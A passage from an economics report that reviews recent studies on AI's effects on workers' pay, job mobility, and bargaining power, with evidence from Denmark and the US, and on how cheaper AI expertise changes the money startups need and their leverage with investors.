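| No AI | None | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | One | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Both | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | One | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | Both | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

Suppose a worker splits the day equally between two tasks. If AI takes over one of them, output doubles even if the AI is no better at it than the worker was, because the worker can spend the whole day on the other. As long as AI cannot do that second task, every improvement in AI makes the worker more valuable. Once AI can do both, the worker's position is no stronger than it was before AI, and further improvements weaken it.

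In the bargaining formula, if the worker's outside option stays the same, pay rises when AI adds more to the worker's output than to the employer's fallback, and falls when it adds less. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the output and the fallback can grow at the same time, so better AI has no predictable effect on pay once full automation becomes credible.

The worker gains only if the remaining task is essential, few other people can do it, and customers want more of the product. If many people can do the task, the employer can hire someone else. Gans gives the example of lawyers who no longer need to review routine documents. They might spend the time on strategy and attract more clients, or there might be less work for lawyers. In software, people who check AI-written code may be in the stronger position for now.

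Jobs with few tasks are the most vulnerable. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas argues that because bringing AI into a firm is expensive, firms are more likely to invest where they can automate a whole job.

In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), pay rises throughout the transition for workers whom AI complements. Workers whom AI can fully replace earn a wage equal to the price of AI that does the same work, so their pay falls as AI gets cheaper and starts to rise again only after the transition ends. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, firms save less by automating as wages fall, so some people keep their jobs but earn little more than the machine would cost. These workers then have less to spend, which hurts firms much as layoffs would.

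The advantage of doing what AI cannot may be temporary. *Organizing Intelligence* gives an example in which AI improves only at coordination. Firms grow larger, which at first makes human coordinators more valuable, but their pay falls as AI improves further.

### Smaller skill differences in Denmark

An experienced worker's bargaining power depends partly on how much better they are than other candidates. *Kompetencer, tempo og fordeling* (Hau 2026), an article on the Danish labour market, calls the narrowing of this gap the levelling effect. In the experiments it reviews, people new to a task became 30–50% more productive with AI, while experienced people often gained little on routine work such as memos, minutes and simple code. On complex work, they may gain more, because beginners miss the AI's mistakes.

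Suppose the employer could replace the experienced worker, who produces $200,000, with a beginner who produces $140,000 and costs $90,000. The employer's fallback is then worth $50,000, and the experienced worker earns $125,000. If AI raises the beginner's output to $180,000 at the same pay, the fallback rises to $90,000 and the experienced worker's wage falls to $105,000, even though nobody has lost a job and the experienced worker produces as much as before. The wage would fall less if employers competed for beginners and bid up their pay.

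Danish pay systems differ in how much they leave to this kind of comparison. Hau divides the part of the labour market where the main union and employer confederations negotiate into three groups:

- In about 20% of it, mainly transport, slaughterhouses and cleaning, sector agreements fix the rates of pay, so differences in individual skill hardly matter.
- In about 60%, the agreement sets a minimum, and workplaces negotiate additions for qualifications and performance.
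- In the other 20%, the agreement sets no rate, and workplaces negotiate the whole salary. Lawyers, consultants, IT specialists and engineers are in this group.

The levelling effect therefore threatens knowledge workers most, because their pay depends most on individual skill and their work is among the most exposed to generative AI. Employers may also act before the effect appears. If they expect beginners with AI to match experienced staff in a few years, they have less reason to pay for training now.

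Hau found that neither unions nor employers had addressed this risk. A union panel on AI welcomed smaller skill differences as a way to give more people a voice, but didn't consider how they would affect pay. The employers' main paper discussed training at length but never mentioned wage negotiations. The risk is still hypothetical, though. Hau knows of no study of the levelling effect inside Danish firms, and cites data on about 25,000 Danish employees that rule out AI having changed pay by more than 1–2%.

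Hau suggests moving part of the negotiation above the level of individual workplaces. Sector agreements could require firms to share productivity gains, and laws could limit the use of AI in some roles. Unions and employers could also try temporary agreements that they must renegotiate after seeing the results.

Collective bargaining could win workers a larger share of the surplus and also leave the employer with worse alternatives to a deal. An employer can manage without one accountant if the others check the AI's work, but it may have no useful fallback if they all stop work together. Workers have this advantage only as long as someone has to check the AI's work.

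## Have workers in exposed occupations lost pay or mobility so far?

In the United States, young people are finding it harder to get into the occupations most exposed to AI, and people already in exposed office jobs are changing employers less often. The evidence on pay is mixed. One detailed US study finds clear losses, but base salaries have changed little in US payroll records, and a Danish study finds no effect on the earnings of people who use AI.

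### Pay in exposed office jobs

Azar and colleagues studied US industries such as finance, information and professional services. They took median hourly pay by occupation and industry, up to 2025, from an official survey of employers. They also used data up to June 2026 from Revelio, a company that builds work histories from online CVs and professional profiles, to follow about 1.7 million groups of workers, each made up of people in the same occupation, firm and metropolitan area.

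Every occupation has an exposure score between 0 and 1, the share of its tasks that language models can do or speed up. The researchers compared how pay changed in occupations with higher and lower scores after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Pay in both groups had followed similar paths since 2018, so a gap that opened after the release is more likely to be related to AI.

The table compares jobs near the top of the exposure range (the 90th percentile) with jobs near the bottom (the 10th).

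| Measure | Change in more exposed jobs, relative to less exposed jobs |
|---|---|
| Median hourly pay in 2025, official data | 4.9% lower |
| Pay in job adverts in 2026, Revelio | 8.7% lower |
| Starting pay in 2026, Revelio | 10.8% lower |
| Workers moving to another job each year, 2023–2026 average | 2.8 percentage points lower, a fall of 28.8% |
| Workers leaving and not starting another job within 90 days | No clear change |

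Starting pay should react before median pay, because employers can offer a newcomer less without cutting anyone's salary. The gap in starting pay has grown every year, while the gap in official median pay shrank from 6.7% in 2024 to 4.9% in 2025.

Remote work and higher interest rates could have caused a similar pattern, since both affected many of the same occupations. Azar and colleagues therefore controlled for how often each occupation's job adverts offered remote work before ChatGPT. They also compared occupations only within the same industry and year or, in the Revelio data, within the same firm and year, so that a firm holding down everyone's pay would not affect the result. Changes in new workers' education, experience, sex and race explained little of the fall.

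The size of the loss is much less certain than its direction. In the official data, the average loss over 2023–2025 is 4.6% with weights that make more and less exposed occupations easier to compare, but only a little over 1% without them.

The starting-pay figure has a different weakness. Revelio estimates many salaries from job adverts, salary websites, visa applications and a household survey, taking into account the firm, job title, location and seniority, so real starting pay may have moved differently. Advertised pay, which Revelio does not have to estimate, also fell. This makes the result more believable, although a new employee may not get the advertised salary.

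Junior positions lost the most, about 7.5% by 2026, compared with 3.2% for mid-level positions and no clear loss for senior ones. Juniors over 40 lost at least as much as those in their twenties, so rank seems to matter more than age. The effect was about twice as large at firms with more than 250 employees as at firms with fewer than 50.

Workers who listed generative AI skills on their profiles earned 8–9% more in starting pay than comparable colleagues who did not. But starting pay fell in the groups where these skills became more common, so learning to use AI may help a worker compete with colleagues without protecting pay across the occupation.

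### Can workers still leave over pay?

The fall in pay could reflect weaker demand for the work as well as lost bargaining power. Azar and colleagues detected no fall in employment, which seems to be evidence against weaker demand, but their estimate is very imprecise. On the same scale as the pay figures, the central estimate is a fall of about 11%, with a margin of error from a fall of more than a quarter to a rise of about a tenth.

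The drop in job changes is also ambiguous, because people stay in their jobs both when they are content and when they have nowhere else to go. A more direct test is whether workers have become less likely to leave when their employer pays badly. If they have, the employer can hold pay down without losing staff.

Firms sometimes raise pay because they expect people to leave, which would hide the effect of pay on departures. To avoid this, the study predicted each worker's pay from how generously the same firm paid people in other occupations. It then measured how departures responded to pay before and after ChatGPT's release.

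| | Least exposed fifth | Most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in departures when pay is 1% higher, before ChatGPT | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| Fall in departures when pay is 1% higher, after ChatGPT | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Implied pay per dollar contributed, before ChatGPT | $0.79 | $0.91 |
| Implied pay per dollar contributed, after ChatGPT | $0.73 | $0.85 |

The last two rows are calculated with the monopsony formula, assuming that higher pay attracts recruits as strongly as it keeps existing staff. Azar and colleagues treat this calculation as an illustration.

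Departures became less sensitive to pay in both groups, and the change was larger among the most exposed workers. This is the best evidence so far that exposed workers' outside options have got worse. The cause could be weaker demand for their work, choosier employers or difficulty moving into less exposed jobs, but the study cannot distinguish between them. Any of these would give employers less reason to worry about resignations.

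The figures are weaker evidence that employers' power explains why exposed workers' pay fell behind. Even after the change, the most exposed workers were the most likely to leave over pay. The gap between their contribution and their pay grew by 75%, compared with 38% for the least exposed, but it was much smaller to begin with. Both groups lost about six cents per dollar. Greater employer power would therefore have lowered pay by similar amounts in both groups, and something else, such as weaker demand, would have to explain the difference.

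### Danish workers who use chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested whether people's earnings change when they start to use AI at work. They found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out effects larger than 2%.

Researchers surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development and marketing, and linked the answers to government records up to December 2024. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT's release. Users earned more than non-users, but they already did before chatbots arrived.

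Low use does not explain the result. According to *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary by RFBerlin, which published the latest version of the study, 43% of the workers had employers who encouraged them to use chatbots. Earnings did not change even among daily users or people who said AI saved them more than an hour a day, and 98% of users said chatbots had not affected their pay.

Even so, if the time savings are real, employers may be getting more work for the same salary, since most users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. But workers' estimates of time saved are a poor measure of extra output, and the study does not show that employers earned more.

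The comparison would also miss any harm that users and non-users share. If the threat of replacement holds down pay across a whole occupation, the gap between users and non-users stays the same. The study is therefore strong evidence that adopting AI had not reduced Danish workers' earnings by the end of 2024, but much weaker evidence about AI's effect on their occupations as a whole.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI users were slightly more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, often to IT support or clerical work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. People often switch because they have found a better-paid job, so AI may explain little of this difference, but the finding is some evidence that AI can help some workers move into better-paid work.

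### Fewer openings for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million US workers each month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, with 89 workers for every 110 there would have been. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

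Firms mostly hired fewer young people and did not push out more of those they had. Departures also fell, and among young people they fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in barely exposed ones. This fits the lower mobility in the Revelio data.

So far, the youngest newcomers have had more trouble entering exposed occupations, while experienced workers have largely kept their jobs. This does not match the optimistic argument that cheap expertise will let newcomers into skilled occupations.

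One possible reason is that AI is better at codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, than at tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. Graduates bring mostly codified knowledge to a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used each occupation's education, experience and training requirements to estimate how much of each kind of knowledge it needs. Entry-level employment grew more slowly where codified knowledge mattered more, and employment of experienced workers grew faster where tacit knowledge mattered more. After they controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, only the pattern for experienced workers was still clear.

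They also looked at how people use Anthropic's Claude models for the tasks in each occupation. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tended to hand whole tasks to the AI, with no similar decline where users tended to work with it on the task.

Base salaries changed by similar amounts in more and less exposed jobs, and new recruits aged 22 to 25 started on about the same base pay as they would have in less exposed work. Workers in exposed jobs who stayed with one employer got slightly smaller raises. The records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up a large part of pay in some of the most exposed occupations, so employers could have cut total pay without lowering base salaries.

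Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and give several reasons for caution:

- Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. The decline has since gone well past the point where it would only have undone that boom.
- Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from about 18 percentage points to 9. Education could be a separate cause, or part of the way AI affects young workers, since graduates' knowledge is largely codified.
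- Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data and only 2 in a large national survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, but not for education, health and public administration.

Unemployment figures are less alarming. *What is really happening to jobs*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford economic policy institute SIEPR, reports that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of US workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. This is good evidence against mass layoffs caused by AI. But official statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so these figures leave out graduates who have never had a job. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

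The brief also questions the timing, because hiring in exposed occupations began to weaken in 2022, when interest rates were rising and AI models could do far less than they can now. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls in earlier work, the decline was not notable until 2024, by which time AI was a more plausible cause.

Evidence conflicts on how firms' adoption of AI affects junior employment. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites US research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors. In Denmark, early-career jobs in exposed occupations also declined, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms adopting AI did not drive the decline.

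Fewer openings, whatever the cause, leave people who already have jobs with weaker alternatives to their current employer. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study, *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Dodini and Smith examined online job adverts in Texas. Comparing jobs within the same industry, they estimated that an occupation in which AI could automate an extra 10% of tasks had about 8% fewer adverts by early 2025 than it would otherwise have had. Fewer than half of typical adverts asked for more than two years' experience, so beginners probably lost the most opportunities.

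### Other studies of pay by occupation

In February 2026, Davis, an economist at the Dallas Fed, compared pay growth with AI exposure in 205 US occupations and found no overall relationship (*AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*). Davis then separated the occupations by their experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers' pay exceeds beginners' pay. The median premium was 40%, but it exceeded 100% in some occupations, including lawyers and credit analysts.

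| Experience premium in the occupation | Change in annual pay growth with one standard deviation more AI exposure |
|---|---|
| None | −0.28 percentage points |
| Median (40%) | −0.05 points, too small to distinguish from zero |
| High (90th percentile) | About +0.2 points |

These results fit the idea that AI replaces codified knowledge and makes tacit knowledge more valuable. They would also explain why a simple average shows no effect, since gains in some occupations cancel out losses in others.

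However, average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise when firms stop hiring beginners. Suppose a team has eight experienced workers on $120,000 and two beginners on $60,000. If the beginners leave and the firm does not replace them, average pay rises from $108,000 to $120,000. Something similar may have happened in computer systems design, where employment fell by 5% after late 2022 while average weekly pay rose by 16.7%, more than twice the national rate.

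*Practice Makes Perfect* (October 2026) also finds that AI's effect varies with experience. The estimated effect of exposure on the value of an extra year of experience switches sign partway through a career. The model assumes this effect changes at a constant rate, so it could miss a more complicated pattern.

The European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) found that US occupations at high risk of substitution by AI had slower employment growth between 2019 and 2025 than those at low risk, but no significant difference in pay growth. It used median hourly pay from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which also produced the official data in Azar and colleagues' study, according to a copy of the ECB analysis posted by EACCNY, a business association. The two studies use different methods and definitions of exposure, but the ECB result is another reason to doubt that official pay data show a large loss.

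Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found that real pay grew 6.7 percentage points less in highly exposed occupations than in others after ChatGPT's release. They measured exposure by how much of an occupation's work people had been doing with Claude, and counted a score of at least 0.5 as high. The effect was largest for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, at 10.7%, and there was no clear effect for the highest-paid quarter.

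Both authors work for Apollo Global Management, an investment firm with an interest in how AI affects company profits. Slok, its chief economist, argued in May that there was no evidence of job losses from AI, as Lichtenberg reported in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company’s AI* (2026). The July paper repeats that view and adds that firms are keeping AI's productivity gains by holding down wages.

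The evidence for that explanation is thin. Only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese report of a CNBC story. The paper has no data on profits or output, so it cannot show who received the gains. It finds no overall effect on employment, but it does find large falls in both pay and employment in exposed service occupations. That combination looks more like weak demand than employers paying the same staff less.

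### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once, so no single difference is likely to explain all the disagreement.

| Study | Latest data | Comparison | Measure of pay | Result for pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues | June 2026 | More and less exposed US occupations in the same industry or firm | Median, advertised and starting pay | 4.9–10.8% lower |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | Danish AI users and non-users in the same occupation | Earnings | No effect above 2% |
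| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | More and less exposed US occupations | Base salary | Little difference |
| ECB | 2025 | US occupations at high and low risk of substitution | Median hourly pay | No significant difference |
| Edlich and Slok | 2025 | US occupations with high and low use of Claude | Average annual pay | 6.7% lower |

Danish collective agreements could protect some workers from pay cuts that American employers could impose. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to affect pay more than employment in the US because workers there have a weaker safety net, 凤凰网科技 reports. But the US studies disagree with one another, so differences between countries cannot fully explain the mixed results. Losses have also been reported outside the US. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* estimates that wages fell by about 17.5% in 2023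 for each standard-deviation increase in a neighbourhood's exposure to AI. A fall that large so soon after ChatGPT's release is hard to attribute to AI alone.

The Danish records end in December 2024, and AI has become much more capable since. If the losses came only with newer models, both studies could be right. But Azar and colleagues found that median pay was already 6.7% lower and starting pay about 4% lower in 2024, so the difference in dates can explain only part of the gap between the studies' results.

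Azar and colleagues measured what AI could do in each occupation, while Humlum and Vestergaard measured whether people used it. The groups being compared probably matter more than the measure used. Edlich and Slok used data on actual use and still found a loss, because they compared whole occupations. Azar and colleagues also found a loss, though a smaller one, when they replaced potential exposure with observed use. AI could lower pay throughout an occupation without changing the pay gap between workers who use it and those who don't.

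All the US studies in the table compare pay in exposed occupations with pay elsewhere, so the losses they find are relative and may not be pay cuts. If pay rises by 2% in exposed jobs and 7% in others, exposed workers fall almost 5% behind even though their pay has risen. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute told CNBC that part of the gap might arise this way, because firms that save money on software can spend it elsewhere and raise demand for other workers.

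This is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Real pay in the occupations that Edlich and Slok studied rose by an average of only 0.4% between 2022 and 2024, so an occupation that fell 5% behind probably had a real pay cut. If other jobs had become much more attractive, exposed workers should also have moved to them more often, unless they lacked the skills, but Azar and colleagues found fewer moves.

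Most employees' salaries change slowly, so a loss of pay should appear first among new recruits. That would explain why Azar and colleagues found a larger fall in starting pay than in median pay. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues, with data up to the same month, found no obvious link between exposure and starting pay among young recruits, and slightly faster growth in starting pay among older ones, which slow salary changes do not explain.

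This is the hardest disagreement to resolve. The payroll records show actual base salaries, while many of the Revelio figures are estimates. But Azar and colleagues compared occupations within the same firm and focused on office industries, where AI is most likely to matter. The payroll comparison of starting pay covers a wider range of work and makes fewer adjustments. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses official US records of new recruits' earnings, but its estimates are too imprecise to resolve the disagreement, and they cover only people who found a job and stayed in it for at least a full quarter.

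## Does cheaper expertise reduce the money needed to start a competitor?

Most young firms pay wages long before customers pay them, so somebody has to cover the difference. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (2026), Gupta, Qian and colleagues studied US startups that averaged about $1.5 million a year in payroll and about $0.7 million in sales. A founder who can replace part of that payroll with AI should need less money from investors.

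### Three people instead of ten

Suppose a startup takes 18 months to break even, has no sales before then, and spends money only on staff and AI. Ten people at $150,000 a year would cost $2.25 million over that time. Three people at the same salary plus $200,000 a year of AI would cost $975,000, which is 57% less.

Rivals can make the same saving, though. If more of them enter and prices fall, each firm may take longer to find enough paying customers.

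| | Cost per year | Time to break even | Money needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people, no AI | $1.5 million | 18 months | $2.25 million |
| Three people with AI | $650,000 | 18 months | $975,000 |
| Three people with AI, and rivals do the same | $650,000 | 36 months | $1.95 million |

In the last row, only $300,000 of the $1.275 million saving is left. The whole saving would disappear if breaking even took about three and a half years. A rival that still has $2.25 million could also spend the difference on advertising or more AI, and the cheaper startup might have to match that spending.

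*Are VC Round Sizes Shrinking or Exploding Right Now* (Walker, 2025) reports Carta's data on US startups. The data give some support both to the idea that cheaper expertise reduces the money a startup needs and to the idea that competition uses up the saving. Between 2020 and 2024, the median seed round, an early sale of shares to investors, grew by 31% after inflation. Later-stage rounds were flat or smaller, and the latest-stage rounds shrank by 40–50%. Startup funding boomed and crashed during those years, so AI may explain little of these changes. Walker also suggests that some founders now raise a larger seed round because they expect never to raise another. Those founders could raise less in total, even with a larger seed round.

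### What happened at 94,789 startups

Gupta and colleagues followed 94,789 US startups that began between 2018 and 2021 and might attract venture capital (money from funds that buy shares in young companies). They measured each startup's exposure to generative AI by listing its employees' occupations just before ChatGPT's release and averaging existing estimates of how much of each occupation's work the technology could do. They compared more and less exposed startups in the same industry and state, before and after the release, up to August 2025. Employment in the two groups had followed similar paths before the release.

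They used a simpler comparison for investors and markets, comparing those with above-median exposure to the rest. A market here is one industry in one state.

| Comparison | Outcome | Change after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully exposed startups and unexposed ones | Employment | 8% lower |
| | Chance of being in the top fifth for sales | 25% higher |
| | Chance of getting venture capital | 21% higher |
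| | Total money raised | 50% higher, but very uncertain |
| More and less exposed investors | Average first investment in a startup | 12% smaller |
| | Number of new investments | 7% higher |
| More and less exposed markets | New startups | 6% more |
| | Total startup employment | No clear change |

Nine in ten startups had an exposure score of 0.5 or less, so full exposure is a theoretical extreme. At the median score of 0.41, employment fell by 3.1%. The same calculation for payroll gives a fall of about 3.6%, or roughly $50,000 a year for an average startup. By comparison, the hypothetical startup above saves more than $1 million a year on pay.

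New firms may save more than these did, because they can plan around AI from the start and have no existing staff to cut. AI has also improved a lot since August 2025. But new startups in the more exposed markets were only about 7% smaller than they would otherwise have been, and that estimate is imprecise, so replacing most of a startup's staff with AI was not typical up to 2025.

The people who lost their jobs were mostly junior staff and people who carried out work rather than managed it. The startups kept hiring at about the same rate, but departures rose by a quarter at full exposure. In the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, by contrast, firms mainly hired fewer young people. More of those who left the startups went at least six months without work, and more took lower-paid jobs. The number who left to start their own firm did not clearly rise, so the employees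 whom AI displaced were generally not the newcomers who gained from cheaper entry.

Founders with technical skills saved the most on hiring other experts. At full exposure, employment fell by about 19% where a founder had a computer science degree and 14% where a founder had worked as a programmer, compared with 3–5% for other founders. Neither experience of starting companies nor earlier venture funding made a clear difference.

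The sales result is encouraging for newcomers because it suggests that the exposed firms were not simply shrinking, although Gupta and colleagues could match fewer than half of the startups to sales data. Investors responded by putting more money into the exposed firms. A startup that produces more per employee may need less money and still raise more, because it has become a better investment.

First investments got smaller, as the optimistic argument predicts. But they had averaged $7.9 million before ChatGPT, so a 12% cut still left about $7 million. The funding crash could also explain the drop. If the 2021 boom had inflated first rounds most in exposed industries such as software, those rounds would have shrunk most even without AI.

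*Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) cites research by Heller and Asam that found a larger effect on staffing. Software startups more exposed to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, got their first funding 19% faster and employed 20% fewer developers.

### An experiment with 515 startups

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) avoids the problem of the funding crash with a randomised experiment on 515 fast-growing startups around the world. All received AI credits and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice.

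The first group found 44% more uses for AI than the other group and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Its demand for outside investment was 39.5% lower, but its demand for labour was about the same, so lower payrolls cannot explain the smaller need for money. More likely, revenue from customers covered more of the firms' costs.

This is good evidence that AI can make a startup less dependent on investors, but both groups had AI, so the experiment measured the benefit of knowing where to use it, which is a scarce skill. The revenue gains were also largest among the top tenth of firms, so a typical founder may have gained much less than the average. And founders don't always raise the amount they want.

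### Does the money move from people to AI?

A smaller payroll saves money only if the AI costs less than the people did. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tested this for freelancers, not employees, using data from Ramp, which handles card and invoice payments for businesses. It tracked what thousands of firms spent on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr, and what they paid OpenAI and Anthropic, from 2021 to 2025.

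More than half of the businesses that used these marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. Stevens divided firms into four groups by how heavily they had relied on freelancers before ChatGPT, then compared how each group's spending changed. The firms that had relied on freelancers most spent $0.03 more on AI for every $1 they cut from freelance spending. Firms in the next group spent $0.30 more.

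The founder in the invented example replaces $1.05 million of pay with $200,000 of AI each year, or $0.19 of AI for each dollar of pay, which falls between the two ratios. At $0.03, the startup would need about $722,000 to reach month 18, and at $0.30 it would need about $1.15 million. Doubling the time to break even changes the money needed by more than this tenfold range in the cost of AI does.

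Stevens's ratios don't compare prices for equivalent work, though, and they could make AI look cheaper than it is. A firm may have stopped using freelancers because a project ended or because it hired an employee. The data leave out AI from Google and Microsoft, and the wages of the people who get the AI to work. The heaviest users of freelancers had also been spending unusually large amounts in late 2021, so their spending would probably have fallen anyway.

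The totals also suggest that firms did not simply save money by replacing freelancers with AI. Between late 2021 and late 2025, the share of all spending in the data that went to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. The AI share grew more than five times as much as the freelance share shrank, so firms were buying AI for much more than replacing freelancers.

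Startups that build their products on AI may not need less money. Walker (2026), in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever*, reports that they are growing faster with fewer employees but spending as much as earlier startups or more, because the cost of running AI models replaces the cost of payroll. The source is a short comment on an investment firm's slides, not a study.

### The precedent of cloud computing

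Starting an internet company became much cheaper once before. Until 2006, a founder had to buy enough servers for a successful product before knowing whether anyone wanted it. Amazon then began renting out computing power in small amounts. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) compares first funding rounds from 2002 to 2010 in industries that benefited, such as software and online retail, with those in industries that did not, such as drugs and semiconductors.

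In the industries that benefited, first rounds became about 20% smaller, and investors nearly doubled the number of new startups they backed each year. The founders they backed were younger and less experienced. Investors were less likely to join the board and more likely to abandon a startup after the first round. More of the startups failed, but those that raised a second round had gained 15–20% more in value than comparable startups elsewhere. Ewens and colleagues conclude that investors were backing more long shots rather than just worse companies.

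Cheaper entry therefore helped newcomers whom investors would previously have turned away. But startups that survived for three years had raised as much in total as survivors in other industries. Cloud computing had mostly postponed the need for money until a startup knew whether its product worked. Renting servers could also cost more in the long run. Dropbox, which stores people's files, used Amazon's servers until 2015, then moved to its own because they were cheaper at its size.

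Gupta and colleagues expect AI to reduce labour costs throughout a firm's life, whereas cloud computing mainly reduced the cost of starting one. They may be right about firms that use AI to write code or prepare accounts. But if a firm runs an AI model every time a customer uses its product, its costs grow with its sales, much as Dropbox's did.

### Do investors lose leverage?

A founder who needs less money gains bargaining power with investors if the cost falls far enough to pay from savings and early sales, or if more people can afford to invest the smaller amount. Otherwise the founder may be no better off, because someone with $100,000 in savings cannot start a company that needs $975,000 any more than one that needs $2.25 million. There are signs of the second change. New kinds of small investor entered the market after cloud computing arrived. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) also found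 that, since ChatGPT's release, new firms have had fewer shareholders in parts of China where more people already had AI skills.

An example from Ewens and colleagues shows how the cost of a startup's first test affects the founder's share. The startup has a 20% chance of passing the test, such as building a product that customers want. If it passes, it needs another $10 million and then has a 40% chance of being worth $100 million. After passing, it is worth 40% of $100 million, minus the $10 million it still needs, or $30 million. Before the test, it is worth 20% of that, or $6 million. If the test costs $4 million, an investor who pays for it needs two-thirds of the company to break even on average.

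| | Cost of the test | Chance of passing | Value before the test | Investor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original startup | $4 million | 20% | $6 million | 67% |
| Same startup, cheaper test | $2 million | 20% | $6 million | 33% |
| Riskier startup, cheaper test | $2 million | 10% | $3 million | 67% |

When the cost of the test halves, the founder of the original startup keeps two-thirds of the company instead of one-third. The riskier startup could not have raised money before, because its test cost more than the company was worth. Its founder can now get started, but has to give up two-thirds of the company, as the first founder originally did. Cheaper entry could therefore help many founders without changing the average share that investors take.

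The table assumes that investors compete until they only break even. When few people have money to invest, cheaper expertise can make investing more profitable. If a founder has only one willing investor and they evenly split the surplus (the startup's value minus the cost of the test), the investor expects to gain $1 million from the original startup's $2 million surplus. With the cheaper test, the surplus is $4 million, and the investor expects to gain $2 million while investing half as much.

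Wealth also pays for more attempts. An investor with $20 million could originally fund five of these tests and can now fund ten. If the startups succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes rises from 67% to 89%. A founder who puts everything into one startup still has an 80% chance of failing the first test, and may not be able to afford another try. Where AI does the work, a rich competitor can also buy more computing to try more versions of a product at once.

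### The share that founders give up

If investors were losing leverage, founders should be getting a higher price for their shares or selling a smaller stake. *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations* (Dowd, 2026) reports from Carta's records that the median value of a startup at its seed round, including the new money, rose from $16 million to $24 million in the two years to the end of 2025. But the stake investors took at the first two stages fell only slightly, to 19–20%.

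Founders were therefore selling about the same share for much more money. This suggests that investors were competing hard for the startups they wanted, and that these founders still found money useful. Dowd mentions that they may have needed it for AI chips and well-paid AI specialists, although some startups raised more than they had planned simply because investors offered it. *AI-Native Firms* reports similar enthusiasm among investors, who value startups built around AI about as highly as others in the same industry and year, even though the AI startups are 25% smaller.

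Founders of AI companies do keep a larger share of their companies in later funding rounds. After Series B, the third main round, the median founding team at an AI company holds 27.3% of the shares, compared with 21.8% at other companies, according to Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026*. Part of this gap may come from investors' excitement about AI and could disappear if that excitement fades.

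The better terms also go to only a few startups. In 2025, the top tenth of startups that raised money on Carta took about half of the total, while the bottom half shared 14%. A lawyer who advises investors told Dowd that investors now write one $9 million cheque where they would once have written three $3 million cheques. In 2026, the number of early rounds fell while valuations reached new records (Walker, 2026, *Rising Valuations but Fewer Startup Rounds in 2026*).

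This is the opposite of the many small bets that followed cloud computing and that Gupta and colleagues found after ChatGPT. Their investor data end in 2024, and investors may have changed their approach since. Both results could also be true, because Gupta and colleagues compared more exposed investors with less exposed ones, and first rounds can grow everywhere while growing less in exposed industries. Not all the figures show a narrowing. PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a report from a data company and the US venture capital association, estimated that the number or value of first financings in 2025 came close to the highs of 2021.

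Founders whom investors want to back have gained bargaining power, but there is little sign that founders in general can do without investors. Many who fail to raise money seek smaller sums from friends or customers, or close the company.

### Firms that use AI and firms that build it

*AI-scaled startups are poised to disrupt venture capital* (Beltran, 2025) reports two opposing views on whether businesses still need a lot of capital, but the views concern different kinds of company. Sam Tidswell-Norrish, a founder who used to work in private equity, said in 2025, "Capital intensive businesses don't exist anymore." He had in mind a dating app that once took millions of dollars to build. Such a firm uses AI models that somebody else has paid to develop. Matt Harris, a venture capitalist, pointed to OpenAI, which develops such models and had just raised $40 billion.

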